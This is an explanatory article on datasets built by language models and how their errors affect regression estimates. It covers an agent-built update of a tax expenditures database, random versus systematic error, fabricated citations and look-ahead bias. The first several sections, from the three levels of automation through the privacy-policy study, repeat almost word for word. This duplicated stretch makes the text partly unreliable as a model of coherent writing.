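# Random hallucination and systematic bias in research datasets built by language models, and how each distorts regression estimates

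## How do language models turn documents into research data?

Much of the data that economists and political scientists study begins as text. Laws, company filings, government gazettes and newspaper articles contain facts that nobody has yet put in a table, so researchers read the documents and build the table themselves. Each row stands for a unit, such as a country, a firm or a parliamentary bill, and each column for a variable, such as the year a tax law passed. A *cell* is the value of one variable for one unit. A written codebook defines each variable, lists the values it can take and gives the rules for assigning those values from the text.

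Research assistants used to do nearly all of this reading, which kept most such datasets small. Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and write text in reply to a prompt, have cut the cost. Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research on a Loop*, cite one project that ran language models over three million Chinese government documents to record the aims, target industries and tools of industrial policy. Researchers often use the finished table, including any wrong cells, in a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one variable changes with another.

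Afonso and colleagues distinguish three levels of involvement, according to how much of the judgement the researcher hands over.

At the lowest level, the researcher supplies the documents and the model only gives each one a label, with no need to search for anything. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, have models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company. A typical headline reports that a bank earned 94 cents a share when analysts expected 97. They also have models sort bills in the US Congress by policy topic.

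At the middle level, the researcher designs a pipeline, deciding what to read, in what order and how to combine the results, and the model carries out particular steps. A dataset on AI regulation, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), comes close to this arrangement. Anthropic's model Claude Opus found candidate provisions in legal texts and proposed values for the coded fields. A researcher checked every field against the primary source before accepting the record, and records flagged as low-confidence needed two researchers.

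At the highest level, the model also finds the documents. It works as an agent, which means it plans its own steps, searches the web, reads what it finds, chooses between sources that disagree, and fills in the cell. Like a model that labels a supplied headline, an agent can misread a text, but it can also miss the right report or rely on one that a later law has made outdated.

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) measured how well agents fill whole tables, using 228 tables built from Korean web sources. Each of twenty agents found the right rows much more often than it filled a row without a mistake. In one result, the score for finding the right rows was 92.8 out of 100, while the score for rows with every cell correct was 53.7. Part of that gap arises because a single wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong. If each of six cells is right 90 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent,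 all six are right only 53 percent of the time. A regression uses only a few columns, so for most research the row score understates how accurate the data are. But open-ended text cells failed most often, while dates and names were usually right, so a dataset's accuracy can differ a lot between columns.

### A tax database built by an agent

The clearest published example of the highest level is Afonso and colleagues' run for the Global Tax Expenditures Database. Tax expenditures are tax breaks, meaning the exemptions, deductions, credits and reduced rates through which a government gives up revenue. The database covers 218 jurisdictions, and people built the original. *The Global Tax Expenditures Database (GTED) Companion Paper* (Redonda, von Haldenwang and Aliu, 2021) describes their routine. An analyst searches the web in English and in the country's own languages, then checks the sites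 of the parliament, the finance ministry, the tax administration and the statistics office. A reviewer draws at least 25 percent of the tax provisions at random and checks them against the source. If the reviewer finds mistakes, the analyst goes back over the rest and the reviewer draws another 10 percent, and they repeat this until no more errors turn up. A data manager settles disagreements about classification.

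The agent run produced a 2025 update for eight countries: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Barbados, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. In the design stage, one agent rewrote the existing guide for human coders, a list of 18 prompts, as a formal codebook. The codebook had 22 qualitative fields with fixed answer categories, such as whether a country regularly publishes a tax expenditure report, and six numeric estimates of revenue forgone: the total and separate figures for value-added tax, personal income tax, corporate income tax, customs duties and tax holidays. The researchers then froze the codebook. In the implementation stage, another agent applied it to one country at a time and could not add variables or reinterpret the rules.

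Every answer had to include a word-for-word quotation from the source, a web address or page reference, and a precise location such as an article number or table row. When the agent found no usable source, it had to write a gap record describing what it had looked for. A gap record shows that the agent searched and found nothing, whereas a blank spreadsheet cell could also mean that nobody looked.

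The run drew on 129 sources and produced 136 evidence records, each with a quotation. It took 260 calls to a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, at an equivalent cost of about $21. The agent filled all 181 qualitative cells (22 fields for eight countries, plus three extra fields for Barbados and two for Jamaica). It filled 16 of the 48 numeric cells, one of them with a combined figure for personal and corporate income tax in the Dominican Republic.

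The 32 numeric gaps came mostly from a coding rule, so these totals don't show that the agent succeeded on the qualitative side and failed on the numeric side. All of a country's estimates generally had to come from the same year and the same official report, so that a reader could compare the figure for value-added tax with the figure for customs duties. Many reports in the region give separate estimates for the big taxes but combine the small ones. Where that happened, the agent recorded a gap instead of taking a number from another report. A looser rule would have filled more cells, but the numbers would have been harder to compare.

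A full set of qualitative cells shows only that the agent found something to enter in each one. Afonso and colleagues planned a verification stage, in which a separate agent would re-read each cited source and judge whether the quotation supports the value, but they queued it and did not run it. The 136 records are also fewer than the 197 filled cells, so if every cell has a quotation behind it, some quotations must be used for more than one cell.

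Recording a single number can require a lot of judgement. For Argentina's value-added tax, for example, the source table omitted the peso amount from its total row. The agent added the 10,632,064.4 million pesos of relief under the ordinary tax rules to the 1,311,227.6 million under economic promotion schemes. It entered the sum, 11,943,292.0 million pesos, or 1.38 percent of GDP, and attached a note explaining what it had done. The addition is correct, but whether the sum belongs in the cell depends on the coding rule.

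Afonso and colleagues list five risks. Three are errors by the model: it may invent text, misread a real source, or favour the languages and countries it handles best. The other two would remain even if the model made no errors. Web pages move and disappear, so a repeat of the run next year may find different documents, though someone could at least use the frozen codebook and the log of 110 searches to see what changed. Design choices also affect the whole dataset, as the same-report rule did here. As a remedy, they suggest registering the codebook publicly before the run. They present the eight-country table as an exercise and say that a real update of the database would need the verification stage first.

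### Reference values and errors

A cell is wrong if it differs from its *reference value*, the value that a careful reader applying the written coding rule would enter. Ludwig and colleagues describe the reference value as the measurement a researcher would make with unlimited time and resources. The *error* is the model's value minus the reference value.

The error in the Argentine cell depends on the coding rule. If the rule counts relief under promotion schemes, the reference value is 1.38 percent of GDP and the error is zero. If the rule counts only the ordinary tax rules, the reference value is 1.23 percent and the error is plus 0.15 percentage points. The figure is for 2025 and the report came out in September 2025, so the figure must be partly a forecast. The rules that Redonda and colleagues set out in 2021 exclude forecasts, so a coder who followed them strictly would have left the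 cell empty. For a yes-or-no variable, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, a wrong yes is an error of plus 1 and a wrong no is an error of minus 1.

Researchers use a model because obtaining a reference value for every cell is impractical. They can instead check an *audit sample*, a set of cells that they draw by a known random rule and code carefully. Much of the literature calls this a validation sample. Because the draw is random, researchers can use the errors in the sample to estimate the errors in the unchecked cells. The tax run has no audit sample, so its error rate is unknown. Even the missing verification stage would not have supplied an audit sample, since re-reading the cited source does not reveal a better source that the agent never found.

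Many papers call reference values "ground truth", but the term is too strong. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, keep it because everyone uses it, but they mean only that a well-specified definition was carefully applied, even if the definition itself is poor. Tax expenditures are an example, because a tax break exists only relative to a benchmark, the tax system a country treats as normal, and countries choose different benchmarks. Redonda and colleagues report that Dutch tax expenditures rose from roughly 3 percent of GDP in 2013 to roughly 13 percent in 2014, mainly because newer reports began to count general tax credits. The database's rule is to record what the government publishes, so 13 percent is the reference value and a model that enters it has made no error. But anyone who takes the rise to mean that the Netherlands greatly expanded its tax breaks will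 be misled.

People also apply definitions imperfectly. In *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of company privacy policies, a human evaluator labelled statements without seeing the model's labels. The two agreed on the statement's category in 80 of 100 cases. A second evaluator then judged the 20 disagreements without knowing which label came from the model, and preferred the model's label in 15. The human labels were not preferred by a significant margin on any attribute in the study. Twenty disagreements is a small sample, and the second evaluator's judgment is also one person's opinion. But an audit that treated the first evaluator's labels as correct would have counted all 20 disagreements as model errors, including the 15 where the second evaluator preferred the model's label.

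An agreement rate means little without knowing who set the standard. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found that the best models matched an expert-adjudicated standard 87 to 93 percent of the time. Its comparison with human coders assumes trained coders working in good conditions, but aid organisations often rely on programme staff working under time pressure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has a sensible design for this problem. Three human coders and 13 models used the same codebook to label the same 100 randomly drawn texts from each study, so disagreement between a model and a person can be compared with disagreement between two people.

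Ludwig and colleagues reject, I think rightly, the idea of giving up on human standards and defining the variable as whatever a particular model returns. Under that definition, error would always be zero.

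## How do language models turn documents into research data?

Much of the data that economists and political scientists study begins as text in laws, company filings, government gazettes and newspaper articles. Researchers read these documents and record the facts in a table. Each row is a unit, such as a country, a firm or a parliamentary bill, and each column is a variable, such as the year a tax law passed. A *cell* is the value of one variable for one unit. A codebook defines each variable, lists its possible values and gives the rules for choosing a value based on the text.

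Research assistants used to do nearly all of this reading, which kept most such datasets small. Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and write text in reply to a prompt, have cut the cost. *Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026) cites one project that ran language models over three million Chinese government documents to record the aims, target industries and tools of industrial policy. Researchers often use the finished table, including any wrong cells, in a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one variable changes with another.

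Afonso and colleagues distinguish three levels of involvement, according to how much of the judgement the researcher hands over.

In the simplest case, the researcher supplies the documents and the model only labels each one, without having to search for anything. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) use models to sort bills in the US Congress by policy topic and to label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company. A typical headline reports that a bank earned 94 cents a share when analysts expected 97.

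At the middle level, the researcher designs a pipeline and the model carries out particular steps. The researcher decides what to read, in what order, and how to combine the results. A dataset on AI regulation, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), comes close to this arrangement. Anthropic's model Claude Opus found candidate provisions in legal texts and proposed values for the coded fields. A researcher compared every field with the primary source before accepting the record, and any record flagged as low-confidence needed two researchers.

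At the highest level, the model also finds the documents. It works as an agent, planning its own steps, searching the web, reading what it finds, choosing between sources that disagree, and filling in the cell. An agent can misread a document, just as a model labeling a supplied headline can, but it can also miss the right report or use one that a later law has made out of date.

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) measured how well agents fill whole tables, using 228 tables built from Korean web sources. Twenty agents found the right rows much more often than they filled a row without a mistake. In one result, the score for finding the right rows was 92.8 out of 100, while the score for rows with every cell correct was 53.7. Part of that gap arises because errors compound across a row. If each of six cells is right 90 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, all six are right only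 53 percent of the time. A regression uses a few columns rather than the whole row, so the row score overstates the problem for most research. But accuracy can differ a lot between columns, since agents usually got dates and names right and failed most often on open-ended text.

### A tax database built by an agent

Afonso and colleagues tried the highest level on the Global Tax Expenditures Database. Tax expenditures are the exemptions, deductions, credits and reduced rates through which a government gives up revenue. People built the original database, which covers 218 jurisdictions. *The Global Tax Expenditures Database (GTED) Companion Paper* (Redonda, von Haldenwang and Aliu, 2021) describes the process. An analyst searches the web in English and in the country's own languages, then goes through the websites of the parliament, finance ministry, tax administration and statistics office.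 A reviewer draws at least 25 percent of the tax provisions at random and checks them against the source. If the reviewer finds mistakes in the figures, the analyst rechecks the rest and the reviewer draws another 10 percent, until no more errors turn up. A data manager settles disagreements about classification.

The agent run produced a 2025 update for eight countries: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Barbados, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. In the design stage, one agent rewrote the existing guide for human coders, a list of 18 prompts, as a formal codebook. It had 22 qualitative fields with fixed answer categories, such as whether a country regularly publishes a tax expenditure report, and six numeric estimates of revenue forgone. These were the total and separate figures for value-added tax, personal income tax, corporate income tax, customs duties and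 tax holidays. In the implementation stage, another agent applied the fixed codebook to one country at a time and could not add variables or reinterpret the rules.

The agent had to support every answer with a word-for-word quotation from the source, a web address or page reference, and a precise location such as an article number or table row. When it found no usable source, it had to write a gap record describing what it had looked for. A gap record shows that the agent searched and found nothing, whereas a blank spreadsheet cell could also mean that nobody looked.

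The run drew on 129 sources and produced 136 evidence records, each with a quotation. It took 260 calls to a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, at an equivalent cost of about 21 dollars. The agent filled all 181 qualitative cells (22 fields for each of eight countries, plus three extra for Barbados and two for Jamaica). It filled 16 of the 48 numeric cells, including one with a combined figure for personal and corporate income tax in the Dominican Republic.

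Afonso and colleagues trace the 32 numeric gaps to a coding rule. In general, all of a country's estimates had to come from the same year and the same official report, so that a reader could compare the figure for value-added tax with the figure for customs duties. Many reports in the region list large taxes separately but combine small ones. Where that happened, the agent recorded a gap instead of taking a number from another report. Under a looser rule, the agent would have filled more cells, but the numbers would have been harder to compare.

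The qualitative cells are all filled, which shows only that the agent found something to enter in each one. The researchers planned and queued a verification stage, in which a separate agent would re-read each cited source and judge whether the evidence supports the value, but they did not run it. The 136 records are also fewer than the 197 filled cells, so if every cell has a quotation behind it, some quotations must be used for more than one cell.

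Recording a single number can require judgement. For Argentina's value-added tax, the source table omitted the peso amount from its total row. The agent summed two component rows, 10,632,064.4 million pesos of relief under the ordinary tax rules and 1,311,227.6 million under economic promotion schemes. It entered the result, 11,943,292.0 million pesos, or 1.38 percent of GDP, with a note explaining what it had done. The addition is correct, but whether the sum belongs in the cell depends on the coding rule.

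Afonso and colleagues list five risks. Three are errors by the model, which may invent text, misread a real source, or lean towards the languages and countries that dominate its training data. The other two would remain even if the model made no errors. First, web pages move and disappear, so a repeat of the run next year may find different documents, although the fixed codebook and the log of 110 searches at least let someone see what changed. Second, a design choice affects the whole dataset, as the same-report rule did here, so they suggest registering the codebook publicly before the run. They present the eight-country table as an exercise and say that a published update of the database would need the verification stage first.

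### Reference values and errors

A cell is wrong if it differs from the *reference value*, which is what a careful reader applying the written coding rule would enter. Ludwig and colleagues describe the reference value as the measurement a researcher would make with unlimited time and resources. The *error* is the model's value minus the reference value.

The error in the Argentine cell depends on the coding rule. If the rule counts relief under promotion schemes, the reference value is 1.38 percent of GDP and the error is zero. If it counts only the ordinary tax rules, the reference value is 1.23 percent and the error is plus 0.15 percentage points. The figure is for 2025 and the report came out in September 2025, so it must be partly a forecast. The rules that Redonda and colleagues set out in 2021 exclude forecasts, so a coder who followed them strictly would have left the cell empty.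 For a yes-or-no variable, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, a wrong yes is an error of plus 1 and a wrong no is an error of minus 1.

Researchers use a model because they can't produce a reference value for every cell. They can instead draw some cells by a known random rule and code them carefully. This is an *audit sample*, which much of the literature calls a validation sample. Because the draw is random, researchers can use the errors in the sample to estimate the errors in the cells nobody checked. The tax run has no audit sample, so its error rate is unknown. Even the missing verification stage would not have supplied one, since rereading the cited source does not reveal a better source that the agent never found.

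Many papers call reference values "ground truth", which is too strong a term. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, keep the phrase because it is common, but they mean only the careful application of a well-specified definition. The definition itself may be poor. Tax expenditures, for example, are measured against a benchmark, the tax system a country treats as normal, and countries choose different benchmarks. Redonda and colleagues report that Dutch tax expenditures jumped from roughly 3 percent of GDP in 2013 to roughly 13 percent in 2014, mainly because newer reports began to count general tax credits. The database records what the government publishes, so 13 percent is the reference value and a model that enters it has made no error. But anyone who concludes from the jump that the Netherlands greatly expanded its tax breaks that year will be badly misled.

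People also apply definitions imperfectly. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of company privacy policies, had a human evaluator label statements without seeing the model's labels. The evaluator and the model chose the same category for 80 of 100 statements. A second evaluator judged the 20 disagreements without knowing which label came from the model, and preferred the model's label in 15. The human labels did not come out significantly ahead on any attribute in the study. Twenty disagreements is a small sample, and the second evaluator's judgment is also one person's opinion. But an audit that treated the first evaluator's labels as the truth would have counted all 20 disagreements as model errors, including the 15 where the second evaluator preferred the model's label.

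An agreement rate means little until one knows who set the standard. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found that the best models matched an expert-adjudicated standard 87 to 93 percent of the time. That may be better than what many aid organisations get now, since their staff often code interviews under time pressure and without training in the codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sensibly had three human coders and 13 models label the same 100 randomly drawn texts from each study with the same codebook, so that one can compare how often a model disagrees with a person and how often two people disagree with each other.

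Ludwig and colleagues point out a problem with defining a variable as whatever a particular model returns instead of by an outside standard. Error would be zero by definition, but every new model or prompt would create a new variable, and researchers could no longer use one study to check another on the same question. Dell and Rambachan add that preferring a written criterion doesn't mean preferring humans to machines. A reader can inspect, dispute and improve the criterion, which nobody can do with a model's billions of internal parameters.

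### Slopes, standard errors, bias and coverage

A simple regression fits a straight line, y = a + bx + e, where y is the outcome, x is the variable that might explain it (the regressor), and e is the difference between y and the line. The *slope* b is the average change in y when x rises by one unit. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has 5,000 bills, half of them from Democratic sponsors and half from Republicans. Let x be 1 for a Democratic sponsor and 0 for a Republican one, and let y be 1 if the bill concerns health and 0 if it doesn't. If 12 percent of the Democratic bills and 8 percent of the Republican bills concern health, the slope is 0.04, the difference between the two shares.

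A different sample of 5,000 bills would give a slightly different slope. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation, here about 0.0085. Researchers usually report a 95 percent confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.023 to 0.057. Four times as many bills would halve the standard error.

*Bias* is the gap between the average estimate over many repeated samples and the true slope, meaning the slope that the reference values would give. Suppose the true slope is 0.04, but the model's labels put the health shares at 14 and 8 percent on average. The estimates then centre on 0.06, so the bias is 0.02. The standard error barely changes, to about 0.0088, so the regression output doesn't reveal the bias.

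*Coverage* is how often the 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value over repeated samples, and it should be 95 percent. Ludwig and colleagues measure it on 10,000 bills that trained people had already sorted by topic. They compute the slope from the human labels on all the bills and use it as the target. Then they draw 5,000 bills at random and run a *plug-in regression*, which treats the model's labels as if they were correct. They check whether the resulting interval contains the target, and repeat the draw and the regression 1,000 times for each combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt.

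In the invented example, coverage would be about 38 percent. Collecting more bills lowers coverage because the interval narrows but still centres on 0.06. With 20,000 bills, the interval is half as wide, so it would contain the true slope in about one sample out of 200.

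## What separates a sporadic fabrication from a systematic error?

In the invented example of the health bills, the slope was too large because the model's mistakes added health bills on the Democratic side only. The slope would have been just as wrong if the model had made those labels up, misread the bills or applied a vague coding rule. The phrase "random hallucination" combines three separate questions: whether the model invented the value or misread it, whether the same error recurs when someone runs the model again, and whether the error is related to the variables in the regression. Dividing model errors into random hallucinations, which are assumed to cancel out in a large dataset, and systematic bias, which isn't, hides these distinctions.

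### Three questions about a wrong cell

A *fabrication* is a value with no basis in the source. A misread value comes from the source, but the model took it from the wrong place or misunderstood it. Researchers separate the two differently, so their hallucination rates are hard to compare. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) checked 180 extractions that GPT-4o and the research tool Elicit made from 30 medical articles, and counted seven "confabulations". In five, the tool reported a number that appears nowhere in the article. The other two were a real number with the wrong label and a calculation on the wrong inputs. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, use "hallucinated" more broadly. Their examples include a model giving the size of a control group as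 32 instead of 17, which could easily be a misreading.

Whether a wrong value is invented mainly affects how easy it is to catch. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* had GPT-5 turn surgeons' reports into standard procedure codes. Per 100 reports, the model produced 18.8 codes that don't exist and misinterpreted 15.6 real ones. Anyone with the official list can find the nonexistent codes in seconds, but finding the misinterpreted ones requires reading the report.

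In a regression, the error's relation to the other variables matters most. *Random error* averages zero and is unrelated to the reference value and the other variables in the regression. *Systematic error* has a predictable direction, either overall or for some kinds of unit. Suppose a researcher asks whether towns with Democratic mayors spend more on libraries, and a language model reads the town budgets and enters library spending per resident. The table gives one invented cell for each combination that matters.

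| Origin | On a rerun | Related to | Example cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | Changes | Nothing | A blurred scan shows 30 dollars. The model enters 33 on one run and 27 on the next. |
| Misread | Repeats | Nothing | The model leaves out a state grant of 2 dollars per resident that every town receives, so it enters 28 instead of 30. |
| Misread | Repeats | Mayor's party | The budget lists libraries and museums together, which is more common under Democratic mayors. The model enters the combined 45 dollars instead of 30. |
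| Fabricated | Changes | Mayor's party | A small town reports library spending in a separate document that the model never received. The model enters 41 dollars, then 39, and the true figure is 20. Small towns mostly have Republican mayors. |
| Fabricated | Repeats | True spending | A page is missing by accident. The model enters 35 dollars every time, which is typical for a town, and the true figure is 50. |

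The missing state grant is a systematic error, but it lowers the figures for both groups of towns by 2 dollars, so the difference between the groups stays the same.

Even when chance alone determines which cells a model fabricates, the resulting error usually fails the strict definition of random error. Suppose pages go missing for reasons unrelated to the mayor's party, and the model enters 35 dollars whenever a page is missing. A town that really spends 20 dollars gets an error of plus 15, and a town that spends 50 gets an error of minus 15. In general, if the invented value v is unrelated to the true value t, the covariance of the error v − t with t is minus the variance of t. The invented value therefore tends to be too high where the truth is low and too low where the truth is high. The model could avoid this only if its invented values rose and fell with the true ones, which would require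 some information about the true values.

### Truth, bias, noise and spillovers

Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, give a more formal way to divide up a model's value:

model's value = truth + bias + run-to-run noise + spillovers

A cell's bias is the error that remains after averaging many runs of the same model with the same prompt. Noise is the difference between one run and that average. The cell's bias can depend on everything about the unit, including its text, its outcome and its other variables, and it is different from the bias of a regression slope. In the small town above, if the truth is 20 dollars and many runs average 40, the bias is 20, and a run that returns 41 has noise of plus 1. Averaging ten runs would shrink the noise to about a third of its usual size and leave the bias at 20.

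Spillovers are the effects that other units in the sample have on this cell through the model's training data. For example, a neighbouring town's budget might raise the number. Duan and Pelger treat spillovers as negligible because any one unit is a tiny part of the training text.

Duan and Pelger list hallucination as a source of bias, along with knowledge of later events and training data that cover some subjects, periods or languages poorly. They therefore treat hallucination as a systematic error. This makes sense because what a model tends to invent depends on the document it is reading, and only the variation between runs is noise. But a bias that depends on the document can still be unrelated to the mayor's party. Duan and Pelger include correlation with the outcome and the other variables among the properties of the bias. I read that as something a researcher has to allow for, since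 the strength of the correlation will vary between datasets.

Rerunning a model reveals only its random errors. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from the same medical studies in three sessions, weeks apart. Depending on the model, 76 to 91 percent of outputs matched across sessions for background facts, such as study design, and 45 to 66 percent for outcomes, such as deaths. They used the public chat websites and didn't control the settings. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero. In their main experiment, the models found between 21 and 76 percent of the statistical results they were supposed to extract, depending on the model and the prompt. The omissions were mostly repeatable, since test reruns of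 the same models differed only in formatting.

Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help, because both models can be wrong on the same fields. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was plainly wrong on 25 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one or two fields, but both were wrong on 15. Some fields are harder than others, and the human answer may be wrong in a few, but either way the errors are concentrated in particular fields rather than spread at random.

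### How often do models invent values?

Fabrication is now fairly rare when the model has the right document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on 75 questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no fabrications or distortions, although zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two and GPT-5 Nano produced seven, and these were misunderstandings of the papers' methods. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three models on filling in bibliographic entries. GPT-5 fabricated the most, at 2.2 percent of fields. Missing values were the most common error for all three models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out 13.8 percent.

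Some measured fabrication rates depend heavily on how fabrications are detected. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply a quotation for each fact it extracted, then used software to search for the quotation in the paper. The software failed to find 6 to 8 percent of the quotations, depending on how close a match it required. Excluding quotations from tables and figures lowered the range to 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Either the model invents more when it reads tables, or converting tables into plain text prevents the software from matching genuine quotations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 percent of references in survey papers about language models were fabricated. The revised version, which went back to the papers' source files, put the rate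 at about 0.14 percent.

Results are very different when the model has no document to work from. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* evaluated 300 references on intensive care for brain conditions from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, and found that 28.3 percent matched no existing publication. Chatbots did far better in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which tested how well they find medical studies. Of 7,676 citations, 23 matched no real publication, all of them from Claude, and another 232 cited a real publication but got a detail wrong, such as the year or the lead author.

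This suggests that fabrications cluster where sources are poor. A dataset of countries would probably contain more of them for governments that publish little, and those countries differ from the rest in income and in many other ways. Even if the overall rate of fabrication were low, the rate for those countries would then be much higher.

### Do invented values follow a pattern?

Citations allow a fairly direct test for fabrication, since a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Because searches miss some real works, they counted only failures above the rate from before language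 models were widely used. By August 2025, this excess was 0.2 to 0.4 percent of references in three of the collections and 1.9 percent in SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law. They estimate that papers in the four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

These invented references are sporadic in that they are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small fraction of unmatched references (up to 10 percent) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

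Invented references aren't randomly distributed across papers or names. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors with 62 percent fewer earlier publications than the last authors on comparable papers. Many names in the invented references matched no real researcher, but the real researchers whose names did appear had on average 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than researchers in real references from the same field and month. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common, though Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive.

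If someone counted citations from these reference lists and regressed the counts on the cited researcher's gender or seniority, the error would be correlated with the regressor, because the invented references would add more to senior men's counts. Invented references make up 0.4 percent of the total, so the distortion would usually be small. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the real references in the affected papers go to prominent researchers more often than those in similar papers do. If models suggested many of those references too, the larger distortion comes from real citations, which checking that references exist would not catch.

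The audit counts only the fabricated references that authors left in their papers. An author may delete a reference to a stranger and keep one to a famous colleague, in which case some of the bias toward famous researchers comes from people and not from models. Nobody does this filtering in a dataset that is too large to read, so the bias there could be smaller. The audit is still good evidence against assuming that fabrications are random.

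### Knowledge of later events

Fabrication is one source of directional error, but probably not the main one in data extraction. Another is *look-ahead bias*, in which a value meant to describe what people knew at some date contains later information. This happens because models learn from text written after the events, and it is often unclear when that text was written.

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 to recall quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s, without web access. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The model recalled unemployment well. Its inflation figures were close to the truth after 1990, but in each of the four decades before that they were too high by an average of 0.3 to 1 percentage point. The ten answers barely differed from each other, so repeating the questions did not reveal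 the error.

The direction of the error can also change over time. The model's figures for the growth of industrial production were 4.0 points too low on average in the 1950s and 0.8 points too high in the 2010s. Using them to compare the two decades would understate the slowdown by 4.8 points.

A language model can also blend earlier and later versions of the same statistic. Statistical agencies publish a first figure for GDP growth and then revise it. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first figure, the answers behaved like a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the first figure and one third on the revised one. When they asked for the revised figure, about 40 percent of the weight was on the first one.

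Crane and colleagues then told the model to ignore all data from after the quarter in question, and tested whether its error was related to the next quarter's surprise, which is the difference between that quarter's growth and what professional forecasters had predicted. Holding constant actual growth, its recent history and the forecast, a surprise of plus 1 point went with a recalled value about 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, leaving out 2020, and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. They call this preliminary evidence, which seems right, because the relation disappears without those controls and also in the full period from 1960 to 2024.

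If this leakage between quarters holds up, it is the most awkward kind of error for a regression. Suppose a researcher uses the recalled growth figures to predict growth in the next quarter. The error in the regressor then contains part of the outcome. Such an error is *differential*, meaning that it remains related to the outcome even after accounting for the true regressor and the controls. The leakage also casts some doubt on Duan and Pelger's assumption about spillovers, because if each quarter is a unit, one unit's value is affecting another's. A series of a few hundred famous numbers is also quite unlike a sample of obscure headlines.

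For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues also asked the model for the latest month with available data in each of 13 economic series. On 20.2 percent of days, most answers for at least one series cited a figure that hadn't come out yet. No single series had this problem on more than 7 percent of days, but the combined share was higher because the errors fell on different days in different series. Stale answers, which missed a figure already published, were even more common. A small change in the prompt can reverse the direction of the error. When the researchers told the model to name a release whenever it was at least 51 percent sure, stale answers on consumer prices almost disappeared, but premature ones increased and accuracy fell. The same instruction improved accuracy on construction spending.

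This was a 2024 model working from memory. A model that reads a supplied document relies less on memory, and newer models may also recall more. But better recall doesn't remove look-ahead bias, and may well make it worse. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked as good as standard benchmarks when it was asked to pretend to be in the past, but its forecasts of actual future inflation were largely inaccurate and out of date.

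The strength of the effect also varies between units. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how much a model has memorised about each firm in each period, and tests whether its forecasts are more accurate where it has memorised more. Larger firms presumably get more press coverage and so appear more often in the training data, which would correlate the error with firm size.

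### Thin coverage, buried facts and vague rules

Poor coverage in the training data has a similar effect. In the Federal Reserve study, the typical error for GDP growth was 3.7 points in the 1950s and 1.1 points in the 2010s. Crane and colleagues warn that scarce early data may not explain all of this difference, since the economy was also more volatile in the 1950s and a model that smooths over the swings would make larger errors anyway. Clearer evidence comes from the year before the model's training data stopped, when its errors roughly doubled for most of the series, probably because less had yet been written about those months. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, reports that extraction is also markedly worse for texts that aren't in English, which would give some regions more errors than others in a dataset of countries.

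Even when models have the document, they often miss information in it. Of the errors Li and colleagues counted in 58 medical trials, 87.8 percent were missing fields and 10.3 percent were wrong values. The models tended to miss facts buried in the narrative or spread over several paragraphs. Helms Andersen and colleagues found no meaningful link between an article's length and its errors, so length alone may not be the problem, but they had only 24 errors to analyze. Agents can miss even more. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5's Deep Research mode extracted only 11 percent of the outcomes on the researchers' list.

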